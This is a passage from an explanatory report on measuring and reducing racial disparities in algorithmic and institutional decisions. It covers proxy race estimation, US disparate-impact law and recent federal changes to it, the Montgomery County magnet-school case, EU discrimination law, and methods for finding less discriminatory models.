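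The other common objection is to the idea of changing a person's race. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, give the typical question of whether people whom the police arrested would have been charged had they been of a different race. If the question is taken literally, those people would have had different lives and perhaps never been arrested. A narrower question is whether a prosecutor would decide differently if the same file suggested a different race. Experiments that change the name on a file can answer that, but they leave out everything that happened before the file existed. Kusner and Loftus accept that such experiments can understate discrimination.

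Jung and colleagues think it may be impossible to rigorously define the causal effect of race. They avoid the problem by measuring a gap between groups at equal risk, without claiming that race caused it.

Berk and colleagues use data from 300,000 arraignments in a large American city, adjusting Black defendants' data so that an algorithm treats them as if they were white. This avoids having to imagine what any individual's life would have been like had they been of another race. But they aim for the algorithm to forecast violence for the same proportion of each group, which removes every effect of race on the forecast, including effects through factors that many people would consider legitimate. They chose white defendants as the baseline partly because equality alone doesn't determine how well each group should be treated, and a court could also achieve it by treating everybody worse.

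Someone therefore still has to decide which paths in a causal diagram are legitimate. But the diagram makes it possible to separate the part of a criminal record that reflects conduct from the part that reflects policing, if people can agree on the size of each.

### Small strata, late choices and guessed race

Even when people agree on which factors are legitimate, a dataset can have too few people to control for all of them. The Broward sample has 3,377 defendants. Sorting them by four levels of prior convictions, five age bands, two sexes and ten types of charge produces 400 strata, with an average of about four people of each race in each. If a stratum had 20 Black and 20 white defendants and the detention rate were about 30 per cent, the gap between the two groups would have to be about 28 points before one could be fairly sure that it wasn't due to chance. With 500 of each, a gap of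 about 6 points would be enough.

Merging strata helps, but it can bring back omitted-variable bias. A stratum for "five or more convictions" puts a defendant with five alongside one with 25. If one racial group has more people at the upper end, a judge who decides strictly by the number of convictions will appear to treat that group more harshly. In the frisk study, researchers sorted New York's 76 precincts into three groups by the racial make-up of the people stopped there and found similar disparities in all three.

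The freedom to choose which factors are legitimate is a larger problem when people choose after seeing the results. With ten disputed factors there are 1,024 possible lists. A company that tries many of them can report the one with the smallest gap, a campaigner can report the one with the largest, and both will have a plausible argument for their choice. Writing down the list, with reasons, before anyone sees the results by race helps. Publishing the results under several lists also helps, because a gap that appears under all of them is much harder to dismiss.

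Many auditors don't know anybody's race, because American lenders generally may not ask for it except on mortgages. The usual way to guess it from surname and address is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the racial make-up of the people who have a surname with where the members of each group live:

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose half of the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.03 per cent of all Black Americans and 0.01 per cent of all white Americans. The method then gives someone with that surname who lives there a 75 per cent chance of being Black. Federal regulators relied on such estimates in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026)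 reports that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering them too.

Xin and colleagues show that when an auditor uses the guess in a regression as if it were the person's race, each estimated group contains some people from other groups, so its average is a mixture. Suppose a method labels 100 of 500 drivers as Black, 80 of them correctly, and 400 as white, 360 of them correctly. Every Black driver pays $1,200 for insurance and every white driver pays $1,000. The drivers labelled Black pay $1,160 on average and those labelled white pay $1,020. The auditor finds a gap of $140 when the true gap is $200, although the method labelled 88 per cent of the drivers correctly.

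Suppose instead that the premium depends only on the area, which also determines the race label. Everyone labelled Black pays $1,200 and everyone labelled white pays $1,000. The auditor finds a gap of $200, but the true gap is about $123, because 40 Black drivers live in the cheaper areas and 20 white drivers live in the more expensive ones.

Xin and colleagues found that disparities estimated from guessed race could be smaller or larger than those based on reported race. They matched North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to car insurance prices by postcode area. Errors in the guesses varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and were still related to prices after the usual controls. Earlier work on mortgages had mostly found that guessed race exaggerated disparities, while a study of loan approvals that inferred race from photographs found the opposite.

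The postcode data limit what their test can show, since two neighbours with different driving records count as paying the same price. The mixing, however, follows from the arithmetic, and a larger sample would not remove it. Kallus and colleagues, whose work Xin and her co-authors summarise, proved that when an auditor has only proxies for race, the data are generally compatible with a range of disparities, which they calculate. Even when a lender's audit finds no gap, that range may include a substantial one.

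## Does the law ask for blindness, equal outcomes or justified differences?

An American employer must not turn people down because of their race. If a neutral requirement excludes one racial group more than another, the employer may also have to show that the requirement is needed for the job. But employers don't have to hire every group at the same rate.

The ban on disparate treatment roughly matches blindness, and disparate-impact liability roughly matches conditional statistical parity. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to eliminate disparate-impact liability.

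### How a court judges a neutral requirement

Before 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act banned discrimination in employment, the company opened its other departments but began requiring a high-school diploma to transfer out of the labour department. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees in the better departments to pass two aptitude tests. These requirements were blind to race because they applied to everybody.

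In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court looked at who could meet the company's diploma and test requirements and whether the work needed them. In 1960, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. Duke Power had not studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted job performance, and employees who had neither were doing well in the better departments. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the justices ruled against the company because they read Title VII as covering a practice's consequences as well as its motive.

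Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, describes how a case now proceeds:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt.

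### Where the law and the statistics differ

In a claim of disparate treatment, courts look for a racial purpose, and officials can pursue one through a neutral rule. The test for blindness, which changes only the race on a file, therefore cannot settle the claim. Evidence of a racial purpose can include the history of the decision, what officials said, and whether they departed from their usual procedure.

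A blind rule adopted without such a purpose can produce a very large gap and still be constitutional. Massachusetts once gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, and more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men. In *Feeney* (1979) the Supreme Court upheld the preference because legislators had not adopted it to exclude women.

An auditor who tests for conditional statistical parity chooses which factors count as legitimate and doesn't have to justify them. In a disparate impact case, the employer has to prove that the job needs each disputed requirement, which discourages treating every factor as legitimate.

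The third step has no counterpart in conditional parity. Suppose two tests predict job performance equally well. One passes 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, and the other passes 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. If the test score is the legitimate factor, an employer that hires on either test satisfies conditional parity. Under Title VII, the employer could lose a lawsuit for insisting on the second test.

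Equal outcomes are not a complete defence either. Connecticut required a written test for promotion to supervisor in its welfare department, and 54 per cent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 per cent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 per cent of all Black candidates and 14 per cent of all white candidates, and argued that this made up for the test. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court disagreed, because the people who failed had still faced a barrier that the state had not justified.

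Courts also need some idea of how large a gap must be to suggest disparate impact. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, the rule of thumb is that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's counts as evidence. Berkeley's admission rates of 35 per cent for women and 44 per cent for men would just fail this test, since the women's rate was 79.5 per cent of the men's. Yet the gap nearly vanished within departments.

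In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court considered an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were non-white and most workers in the better jobs were white. The Court refused to compare the two workforces directly. It held that the racial makeup of the better jobs should be compared with that of the people qualified for them, which amounts to conditioning on qualification as a legitimate factor.

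### The turn towards blindness

The 2023 ruling against Harvard and the University of North Carolina ended race-conscious admissions. The justices applied strict scrutiny, which allows a government to use race only if it has a compelling reason and uses race no more than necessary. They applied it even though the universities used race to admit more Black and Hispanic students.

In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) see the same reasoning in the Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after lower courts found that its old map probably diluted Black votes. The Court held that the Voting Rights Act did not justify the new district, and told lower courts to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, a majority of the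 justices referred for the first time to "our colorblind Constitution".

The federal government had already started to withdraw its support for disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases and settlements that relied on it, and look for ways to override state laws that impose it. In a rule published on 10 December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions of its regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by anyone receiving federal money.

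The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, followed with two opinions. On 9 June 2026, in response to a question from the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the office called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because employers can be liable under them for unequal effects alone. In its view, disparate impact is only a way of detecting hidden intent. On 12 June it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, creates no disparate-impact liability.

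These opinions do not bind courts or Congress, and a later administration could reverse them. Employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that private claims and state-law claims are still available.

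| Law | Covers | Source of disparate-impact claims | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | Government decisions | None, since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) | Plaintiffs must prove intent |
| Title VII | Employment | *Griggs* (1971), then Congress in 1991 | Stands, but federal lawyers read it narrowly |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | Stands |
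| Voting Rights Act, section 2 | Voting | Congress in 1982 | Stands, but *Callais* moved it close to a test of intent |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal money | Agency regulations | No private suits since 2001; Justice repealed its provisions in 2025 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending | Regulators' interpretation | Justice Department lawyers deny that such claims exist |

A mortgage lender with a blind model therefore still faces disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, while a lender of personal loans faces much less legal risk from the federal government. Some states have instead tightened their rules. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to cover employers whose use of AI has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent, and to forbid them to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

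### Racial balancing or unexamined barriers?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear disparate-impact lawsuits will make decisions by race to avoid racial disparities in their results. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer has reason to fear such a lawsuit. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office concludes that the threat of liability distorts decisions even where no liability exists.

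*Ricci* shows that this can happen, but a single case from one city is not enough to tell how often. The worry also has some statistical support, since the best way to equalise rates within strata is usually to set different cut-offs by race, which is disparate treatment.

Duke Power could comply with *Griggs* by dropping a requirement it could not justify, without considering any applicant's race. The strongest point in favour of disparate impact law is that employers can often fix an unjustified barrier without looking at anyone's race.

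The Office's position makes even that risky. Its lawyers write that a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer could therefore safely drop a test because it is useless, but might not be safe dropping the same test to hire more Black workers.

Banks and colleagues think the same logic could stop employers from correcting software. Suppose an employer finds that a screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants, so it retrains the model on reweighted data or chooses another model with a smaller gap. A court that follows *Ricci* could call either step discriminatory. They note that the legal scholar Pauline Kim disagrees, arguing that adjusting a model this way does not classify anyone by race.

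The Office would also make requirements much easier to justify. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless a worker proved otherwise. Duke Power might well have won under this standard, because its managers had thought that their requirements would improve the workforce in general. The Office would let employers treat almost any factor as legitimate, which brings conditional parity close to blindness.

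Banks and colleagues think that is the wrong direction when software makes so many decisions. Neither a ban on racial classification nor a ban on racial intent covers a blind model built by people who mean no harm. Disparate impact law does, although they admit it offers little guidance when reducing one disparity increases another, or when a more accurate model widens the gap.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that existing law is better suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who sued the retailer could not point to a common practice, because thousands of managers had each used their own judgement. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everybody, and a plaintiff can run it again with altered inputs. In 2025, a judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, described the company's AI recommendation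 system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler think plaintiffs rarely win because they cannot get the data, and that new law would not help them get it.

They are probably right about ordinary scoring models. Language models are harder to assess, because a test in one setting may reveal little about how they behave in another. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, a description of the company's culture was enough to change the racial gap.

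### The Montgomery County case

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the plaintiff must prove unequal effects but not intent. A plaintiff who challenges a public school under the Equal Protection Clause must prove intent. The Supreme Court will now decide whether that plaintiff must also prove unequal effects, and of what kind.

Montgomery County, Maryland, runs four selective magnet programmes in its middle schools, two in science and mathematics and two in the humanities. In 2013–14, Asian American students were 14.8 per cent of the district's students but held nearly half the magnet places. Black and Hispanic students were nearly half of the district's students but held fewer than 15 per cent of the places. The district changed its admissions from 2017, partly to narrow this gap, and began comparing students' results with those of students at schools with similar poverty levels.

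When the pandemic ruled out the in-person test, the district switched to a lottery. Fifth-graders enter it if they have an A in the relevant subjects, read above grade level and score at or above the 85th percentile on a standard test. The district ranks students only against others at schools with similar poverty levels, so the score needed varies. According to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed for a group of parents, the mathematics cut-off on a county-wide scale was the 93rd percentile for students at the schools with the least poverty and the 60th for students at the schools with the most.

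The parents say that the school district designed the lottery to admit fewer Asian American students, who are concentrated in schools with little poverty. A district court dismissed the case in 2022. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) because its own precedent required it to compare a group's share of places with its share of applicants. The school district screens every fifth-grader, so all of them count as applicants.

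| Programme | Asian American share of applicants, 2021–22 | Share of those admitted, 2021–22 (lottery) | Share of those admitted, 2020–21 (old system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente (science) | 16.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Takoma Park (science) | 13.2% | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| King (humanities) | 16.5% | 32.0% | 24.3% |
| Eastern (humanities) | 13.2% | 22.3% | 23.9% |

Compared with the applicant pool, Asian American students did well in all four programmes. By the court's test, they suffered no harm.

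Compared with the year before, their share of places fell in three of the four. But their share of fifth-graders had also fallen, from 21.9 to 16.5 per cent in one half of the county and from 16.1 to 13.2 per cent in the other. Dividing their share of places by their share of applicants in each year adjusts for this. The ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.8 at Clemente and from 2.2 to 1.6 at Takoma Park, but rose from 1.1 to 1.9 at King and from 1.5 to 1.7 at Eastern. On this measure, their results under the lottery were worse in science and better in the humanities.

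(The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) puts the number of programmes where the Asian American share of places rose at two. The district court's figures show a rise only at King.)

One could also compare students with the same test score. A student at the county's 80th percentile could enter the science lottery from one of the poorest schools but not from one of the richest. If Asian American students are concentrated in the richer schools, as the parents say, they would have a lower chance of admission than other students with the same score. This would violate conditional statistical parity with the test score as the only legitimate factor. If the school's poverty level also counts as a legitimate factor, the violation should largely disappear. Choosing a comparison group therefore means choosing which factors are legitimate, and the judges have to do that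 before they can say whether anybody suffered a disparity.

The earlier ruling was the Fourth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. Thomas Jefferson, a selective high school in Virginia, had dropped its entrance test and reserved places for the top 1.5 per cent of each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent in one year. But Asian American students were 48.6 per cent of applicants, so the judges found no disparate impact on them. Black students were 10 per cent of applicants and received 7.9 per cent of offers.

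Judge Toby Heytens argued that comparing results before and after a change would make each group's results under the old policy a minimum for the new one, so a school could hardly change a rule that had kept some group out. Verdict's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia Offers Controversial and Seemingly Dubious* (2023) replies that the need to prove discriminatory intent already protects such a school. Its example is a state where Latino drivers pass the driving test more often than anyone else, until officials stop printing the instructions in Spanish and the Latino pass rate falls to the average. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, those drivers would have no claim.

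This reply seems right. If plaintiffs have to prove a racial purpose anyway, a school with a neutral reason can defend itself whatever the numbers did. An applicant-pool test adds protection mainly for officials who did have a racial purpose and kept the group at or above its share. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, makes a similar complaint and calls the 2023 decision "badly wrong". (His wife was one of the lawyers for the Virginia plaintiffs.)

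Federal appeals courts disagree about the test for discriminatory effect. The First Circuit, which covers Boston, sided with the Fourth. The Second Circuit let a challenge to New York's selective schools go ahead because the new policy shut some individuals out, even though the number of Asian American students admitted rose in some years. In 2026 the Third Circuit ruled in a Philadelphia case that a group's overall share is only one way to prove a discriminatory effect.

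The Montgomery board replies that all four courts require proof of both intent and effect. It adds that the parents would lose anyway, because the district court found no sign of a racial purpose behind the lottery. The pandemic had forced the change, and most of the officials behind the 2017 policy had left.

The parents had asked whether a court may consider evidence of intent before they prove a disparate impact. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) shows that on 19 October the justices accepted the narrower question of whether the plaintiff must show that the group "suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". They could therefore reject the applicant-pool test and still require proof of some other harm. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the board's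 on 19 January 2027.

### The European approach

European Union law has stricter versions of both American ideas. Direct discrimination (treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic) is illegal, with a few listed exceptions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums, although sex helps predict claims.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage. Under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, which covers work, education, housing and services, such a rule is legal only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme, and the European Court of Justice required it to show a real business need.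 No one has to prove intent, and the ban on indirect discrimination does not depend on a contested reading of a statute.

The EU Court of Justice has also had to choose comparison groups. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said the high meters were a response to tampering. The judges held that all its customers in the city were comparable, whatever their district. Comparing customers only within each district would have hidden the difference in treatment, the same mistake as controlling for neighbourhood in an audit of redlining.

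*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that gave workers protection against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met that condition. Women's rate was 89 per cent of men's, and the Court of Justice thought the gap did not look considerable. But by the same figures, 31.1 per cent of women were unprotected, compared with 22.6 per cent of men, so women were 38 per cent more likely to be unprotected.

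Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined such cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, the work that reanalysed the Berkeley admissions. They found that European judges had no consistent way to choose the comparison or decide how large a gap must be. In their view the judges' best practice is to look at both the people a rule favours and the people it disadvantages, and they proposed a statistic that does so, conditional demographic disparity. For a group a in stratum l, one first subtracts its share of the accepted from its share of the rejected:

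DD(l) = Pr(A = a | rejected, L = l) − Pr(A = a | accepted, L = l)

One then averages over the strata, weighting each by its size:

CDD = Σ Pr(L = l) × DD(l)

A positive number means that the group is over-represented among the rejected. For women in Berkeley's six largest departments, the disparity is 14 points before conditioning and −1.9 points after. The conditional figure is exactly zero if conditional statistical parity holds, but it can also be zero when gaps in different strata cancel out, so a court would still want to see each stratum separately.

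Wachter and her co-authors want companies to calculate the figure as evidence, and judges rather than a program to decide whether discrimination is illegal. Judges would decide which factors belong in L, how large a gap matters and whether the justification holds. This is more modest than making conditional statistical parity a rule for designers, and judges have to defend their choice of legitimate factors in public.

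The calculation requires data on group membership, which European privacy law makes hard to get. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, without a specific exception. Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

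The provider of a high-risk AI system may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems and letting the makers of other AI systems use sensitive data for the same purpose. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data under EU privacy law, so a company can already check for gaps between men and women on the ordinary legal grounds.

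## What can reduce the disparities that conditioning accepts?

A court that detains people based only on prior convictions satisfies conditional statistical parity if convictions count as a legitimate factor. In the first hypothetical example, such a court still detained 15 per cent of one group and 27.5 per cent of the other, because a larger share of the second group had long records. To reduce this gap, a court or company can change the weight its rule gives to each feature, choose a different model, or change what happens to the people the rule selects.

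### Giving each feature its true weight

Part of an accepted gap can come from a legitimate factor that stands in for race. In the unemployment example, the blind model adds 9 points to an unemployed person's predicted risk instead of the true 4. If employment is on the list of legitimate factors, the blind model passes the conditional test, which doesn't detect the extra weight.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove it. It has two steps:

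1. Fit the model with race included, so that race no longer distorts the weights on the other features.
2. Predict everyone's risk with race held at its average, whatever the person's own race.

In the example, the first step recovers the true weights, 0.10 + 0.04X + 0.10A. Since 45 per cent of people belong to the higher-risk group, the second step puts 0.45 in place of A:

s = 0.10 + 0.04X + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.145 + 0.04X

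Everyone out of work now gets a predicted risk of 18.5 per cent, and everyone with a job gets 14.5 per cent. The table compares this with the alternatives. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a person's predicted and true risk.

| Model | Gap in average risk | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 12.0 points | 0 |
| Blind | 4.5 points | 4.3 points |
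| Race held at its average | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Neither race nor employment | 0 | 6.2 points |

Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, an American system that predicts which unemployed people will run out of benefits. They report that the method removes proxy effects and predicts better than a model without the disputed variables. The table ranks the two in the same order.

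The method also helps if the records overstate one group's risk. Suppose heavier policing accounts for all of the 10 points that group membership adds. The first step assigns those points to race, and the second step spreads them evenly over everybody, so they no longer count against the group. The method can't correct a feature that is distorted, such as a criminal record that is longer because police watched one neighbourhood more closely.

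The main drawback is that the corrected scores are no longer right on average for people with or without jobs. In the example, people out of work have an average risk of 21 per cent but an average score of 18.5, and people with jobs have an average risk of 12 per cent but an average score of 14.5. A smaller gap in scores may also leave the decisions unchanged. With a cut-off of 15 per cent, only people out of work are detained, and all of them are, under both the blind model and the corrected one. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, all of them are detained under the blind model and no one is detained under the corrected model.

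### Adjusting one feature at a time

Sharma's framework, published in November 2026, looks for features that reveal race and then alters them. The test divides a feature into bands and finds the band in which members of a group make up the largest share. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold, T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common the band must be among members of the group than among everyone else. If B is 19, the threshold is 83 per cent for a group that is 20 per cent of the population and 37 per cent for a group that is 3 per cent. A fixed threshold of 95 per cent would hardly ever protect the smaller group, because a band would have to be about 600 times more common among its members than among everyone else.

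A lender can sometimes fix a flagged feature by hand. For example, a very long credit history reveals that somebody is old, so the lender could cap the length it counts and keep the rest of the information. Sharma's method automates this by training a second model to correct each person's value based on their other features. Training penalizes large corrections and corrected values that leave the person's group easy to identify. The method needs data on race only during training.

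In artificial data, the corrections reduced the largest group share by 35 to 72 per cent, and every flagged feature then passed the test. When a feature was a strong predictor, the corrected version kept 68 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that deleting the feature would have removed.

Sharma also corrected education, the feature that the test had flagged in the California census data. Accuracy again means the share of pairs of people that the income model ranked correctly.

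| Version of education | Group's largest share in any band | Accuracy gained over deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 1.02 points |
| Small correction | 24.0% | 0.91 points |
| Medium correction | 16.1% | 0.79 points |
| Large correction | 14.0% | 0.52 points |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.11 points |

The medium correction looks like a good bargain, since it removes most of what education revealed about the group and keeps over three-quarters of its value. But these figures describe how much one feature reveals, not how far apart the groups' predicted incomes are. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still identify a group together. The income model can then shift weight onto them, as the blind model did with unemployment. (Sharma's employer, Upstart, paid for the research and has applied for patents on the method.)

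### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In a disparate-impact case about software, the alternative practice a worker can point to is another model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap between groups. Researchers call this a less discriminatory algorithm. Höltgen and Oliver found that leaving sex out of a model's inputs can produce one. A developer can also retrain the same model many times on slightly different random samples and keep the version with the smallest gap.

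Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas tested this on the American income data in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). They sampled up to 100 retrained models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured that model on a different set. Usefulness in the table is the share of high earners the model identifies, minus a penalty for the share of other people it wrongly labels as high earners.

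| Type of model | Change in gap between groups | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (could be chance) |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest (many trees voting), new samples | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |
| Random forest, new random starting points | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |

On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was tiny to begin with, the search produced no reliable improvement.

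Developers could keep retraining models indefinitely in search of a smaller gap, and lenders have complained that nobody has told them when to stop. If models arrive in random order, the chance that the 61st has a smaller gap than all of the first 60 is 1 in 61. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points, the 61st model can reduce it by at most 10 points, so the average reduction is at most about 0.16 points. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a stopping rule. The developer stops when the largest improvement likely from another model is worth less than the cost of training it, and can show the calculation to a court.

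Researchers trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, for an estimated $165 in computing. The gaps between groups often varied by about 20 per cent from the best model to the worst, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5 per cent. After about 60 models, each new one added only hundredths of a per cent.

A real lender would probably gain less. Hays and colleagues trained each model on a sample of 3,000 people, and they expect that more data would make the retrained models more alike. Lenders often have records of hundreds of thousands of people.

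Laufer and colleagues also worked out when a model with no gap in approval rates can be as useful as an existing one. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, and 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would repay a loan. A model's score is the share of good payers it approves minus the share of bad payers it approves. A perfect model scores 1 and leaves a gap of 20 points. Closing that gap by refusing 200 good payers in the first group lowers the score to 0.8. So for any model that scores 0.8 or less, there is an equally useful set of decisions with no gap. Most real models score well below 0.8. For example, a model that approves 75 per cent of good payers and 25 per cent of bad ones scores 0.5.

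This defeats the argument that a gap is mathematically unavoidable, but it doesn't give the lender a usable model, because the alternative decisions rely on knowing who will repay. Similarly, someone with last year's records can always construct a rule that would have been perfect last year. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether one could reasonably expect an alternative to do as well on new people. They also would not punish a firm for rejecting a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap. In their random-forest tests, the search picked the model that proved best on new people less than 40 per cent of the time.

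People outside the company have a harder time finding an alternative. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data, and a rejected applicant has neither.

Inside companies, the obstacles are mostly organisational. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on 35 interviews with people who work on fair lending. Most of those who described how their firms search for fairer models said that the firms drop one feature at a time, retrain and check whether the gap shrinks. A few firms build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. The fair-lending team only advises, and business executives decide whether to accept the alternative. Many firms tolerate almost no loss of accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap, although one interviewee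 pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or even 5 per cent before they retrain it.

Many lenders also keep race data from their model builders for fear of disparate treatment claims. The builders learn that their model failed the test but not why, so they have to guess how to fix it. According to several interviewees, firms do this testing because regulators examine it. One said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". That makes the testing vulnerable now that Justice Department lawyers deny that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact.

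### Class, neighbourhood and school rank

Schools and universities that are not allowed to use race sometimes give an advantage to poorer applicants, to people from certain neighbourhoods or to the top students at every school. These features correlate with race, so favouring them raises the share of students from underrepresented groups. The correlation is imperfect, so part of the advantage goes to applicants from other groups.

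A hypothetical college has 500 places, with 1,600 applicants from Group 1 and 400 from Group 2. Entrance scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100 in Group 1 and from 0 to 80 in Group 2. Three-quarters of Group 2 and a fifth of Group 1 live in a poorer area. Within each group, scores are distributed the same way inside and outside that area.

| Admission rule | Group 1 admitted | Group 2 admitted | Average score |
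|---|---|---|---|
| Above 76 for everybody | 480 | 20 | 87.6 |
| Above 78 for Group 1, above 68 for Group 2 | 440 | 60 | 87.2 |
| Above 64 in the poorer area, above 81.5 elsewhere | 440 | 60 | 86.0 |
| Above 70 in the poorer area, above 78.7 elsewhere | 461 | 39 | 87.2 |

The neighbourhood rule in the third row admits as many members of Group 2 as the rule that uses group membership, but the average score falls by four times as much. Compared with a single cut-off, it admits 93 more people from the poorer area, 48 of whom belong to Group 1. It also turns away the 5 members of Group 2 who live elsewhere and qualified under the single cut-off. If the college limits the fall in scores to that under the rule that uses group membership, as in the last row, the increase in Group 2 is only about half as large.

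Chicago's selective high schools once used racial quotas. The district now sorts neighbourhoods into four tiers by income, education and similar measures, and reserves most places for the best applicants from each tier. In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, Ellison and Pathak (2021) found that at the two most competitive schools, using race would have produced the same increase in minority students while avoiding about three-quarters of the fall in entrance scores under the neighbourhood plan. The plan was also worse than racial quotas at admitting low-income students, although it targets disadvantage directly. Some other race-neutral plans did better, but none restored the earlier share of minority students without a substantial loss.

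The comparison is now theoretical for American universities, but it still tells them what to expect from a substitute.

Plans that reserve places for the top students at each school rely on segregation between schools to reduce racial disparities. If every school had the same racial mix, taking the top few per cent from each would change very little. Even under the plan at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, Black students' share of offers stayed below their share of applicants.

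### Changing what happens to high-risk people

A court still has to decide how to use a risk score. In the earlier stratum of 200 defendants, risk was spread evenly from 0 to 40 per cent in Group 1 and from 20 to 60 per cent in Group 2. The court could raise the cut-off for everybody, or release people under supervision, with regular check-ins or an electronic tag. The last row assumes that supervision halves each person's risk.

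| Policy | Group 1 detained | Group 2 detained | Expected crimes by people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain above 30% | 25 | 75 | 17.5 |
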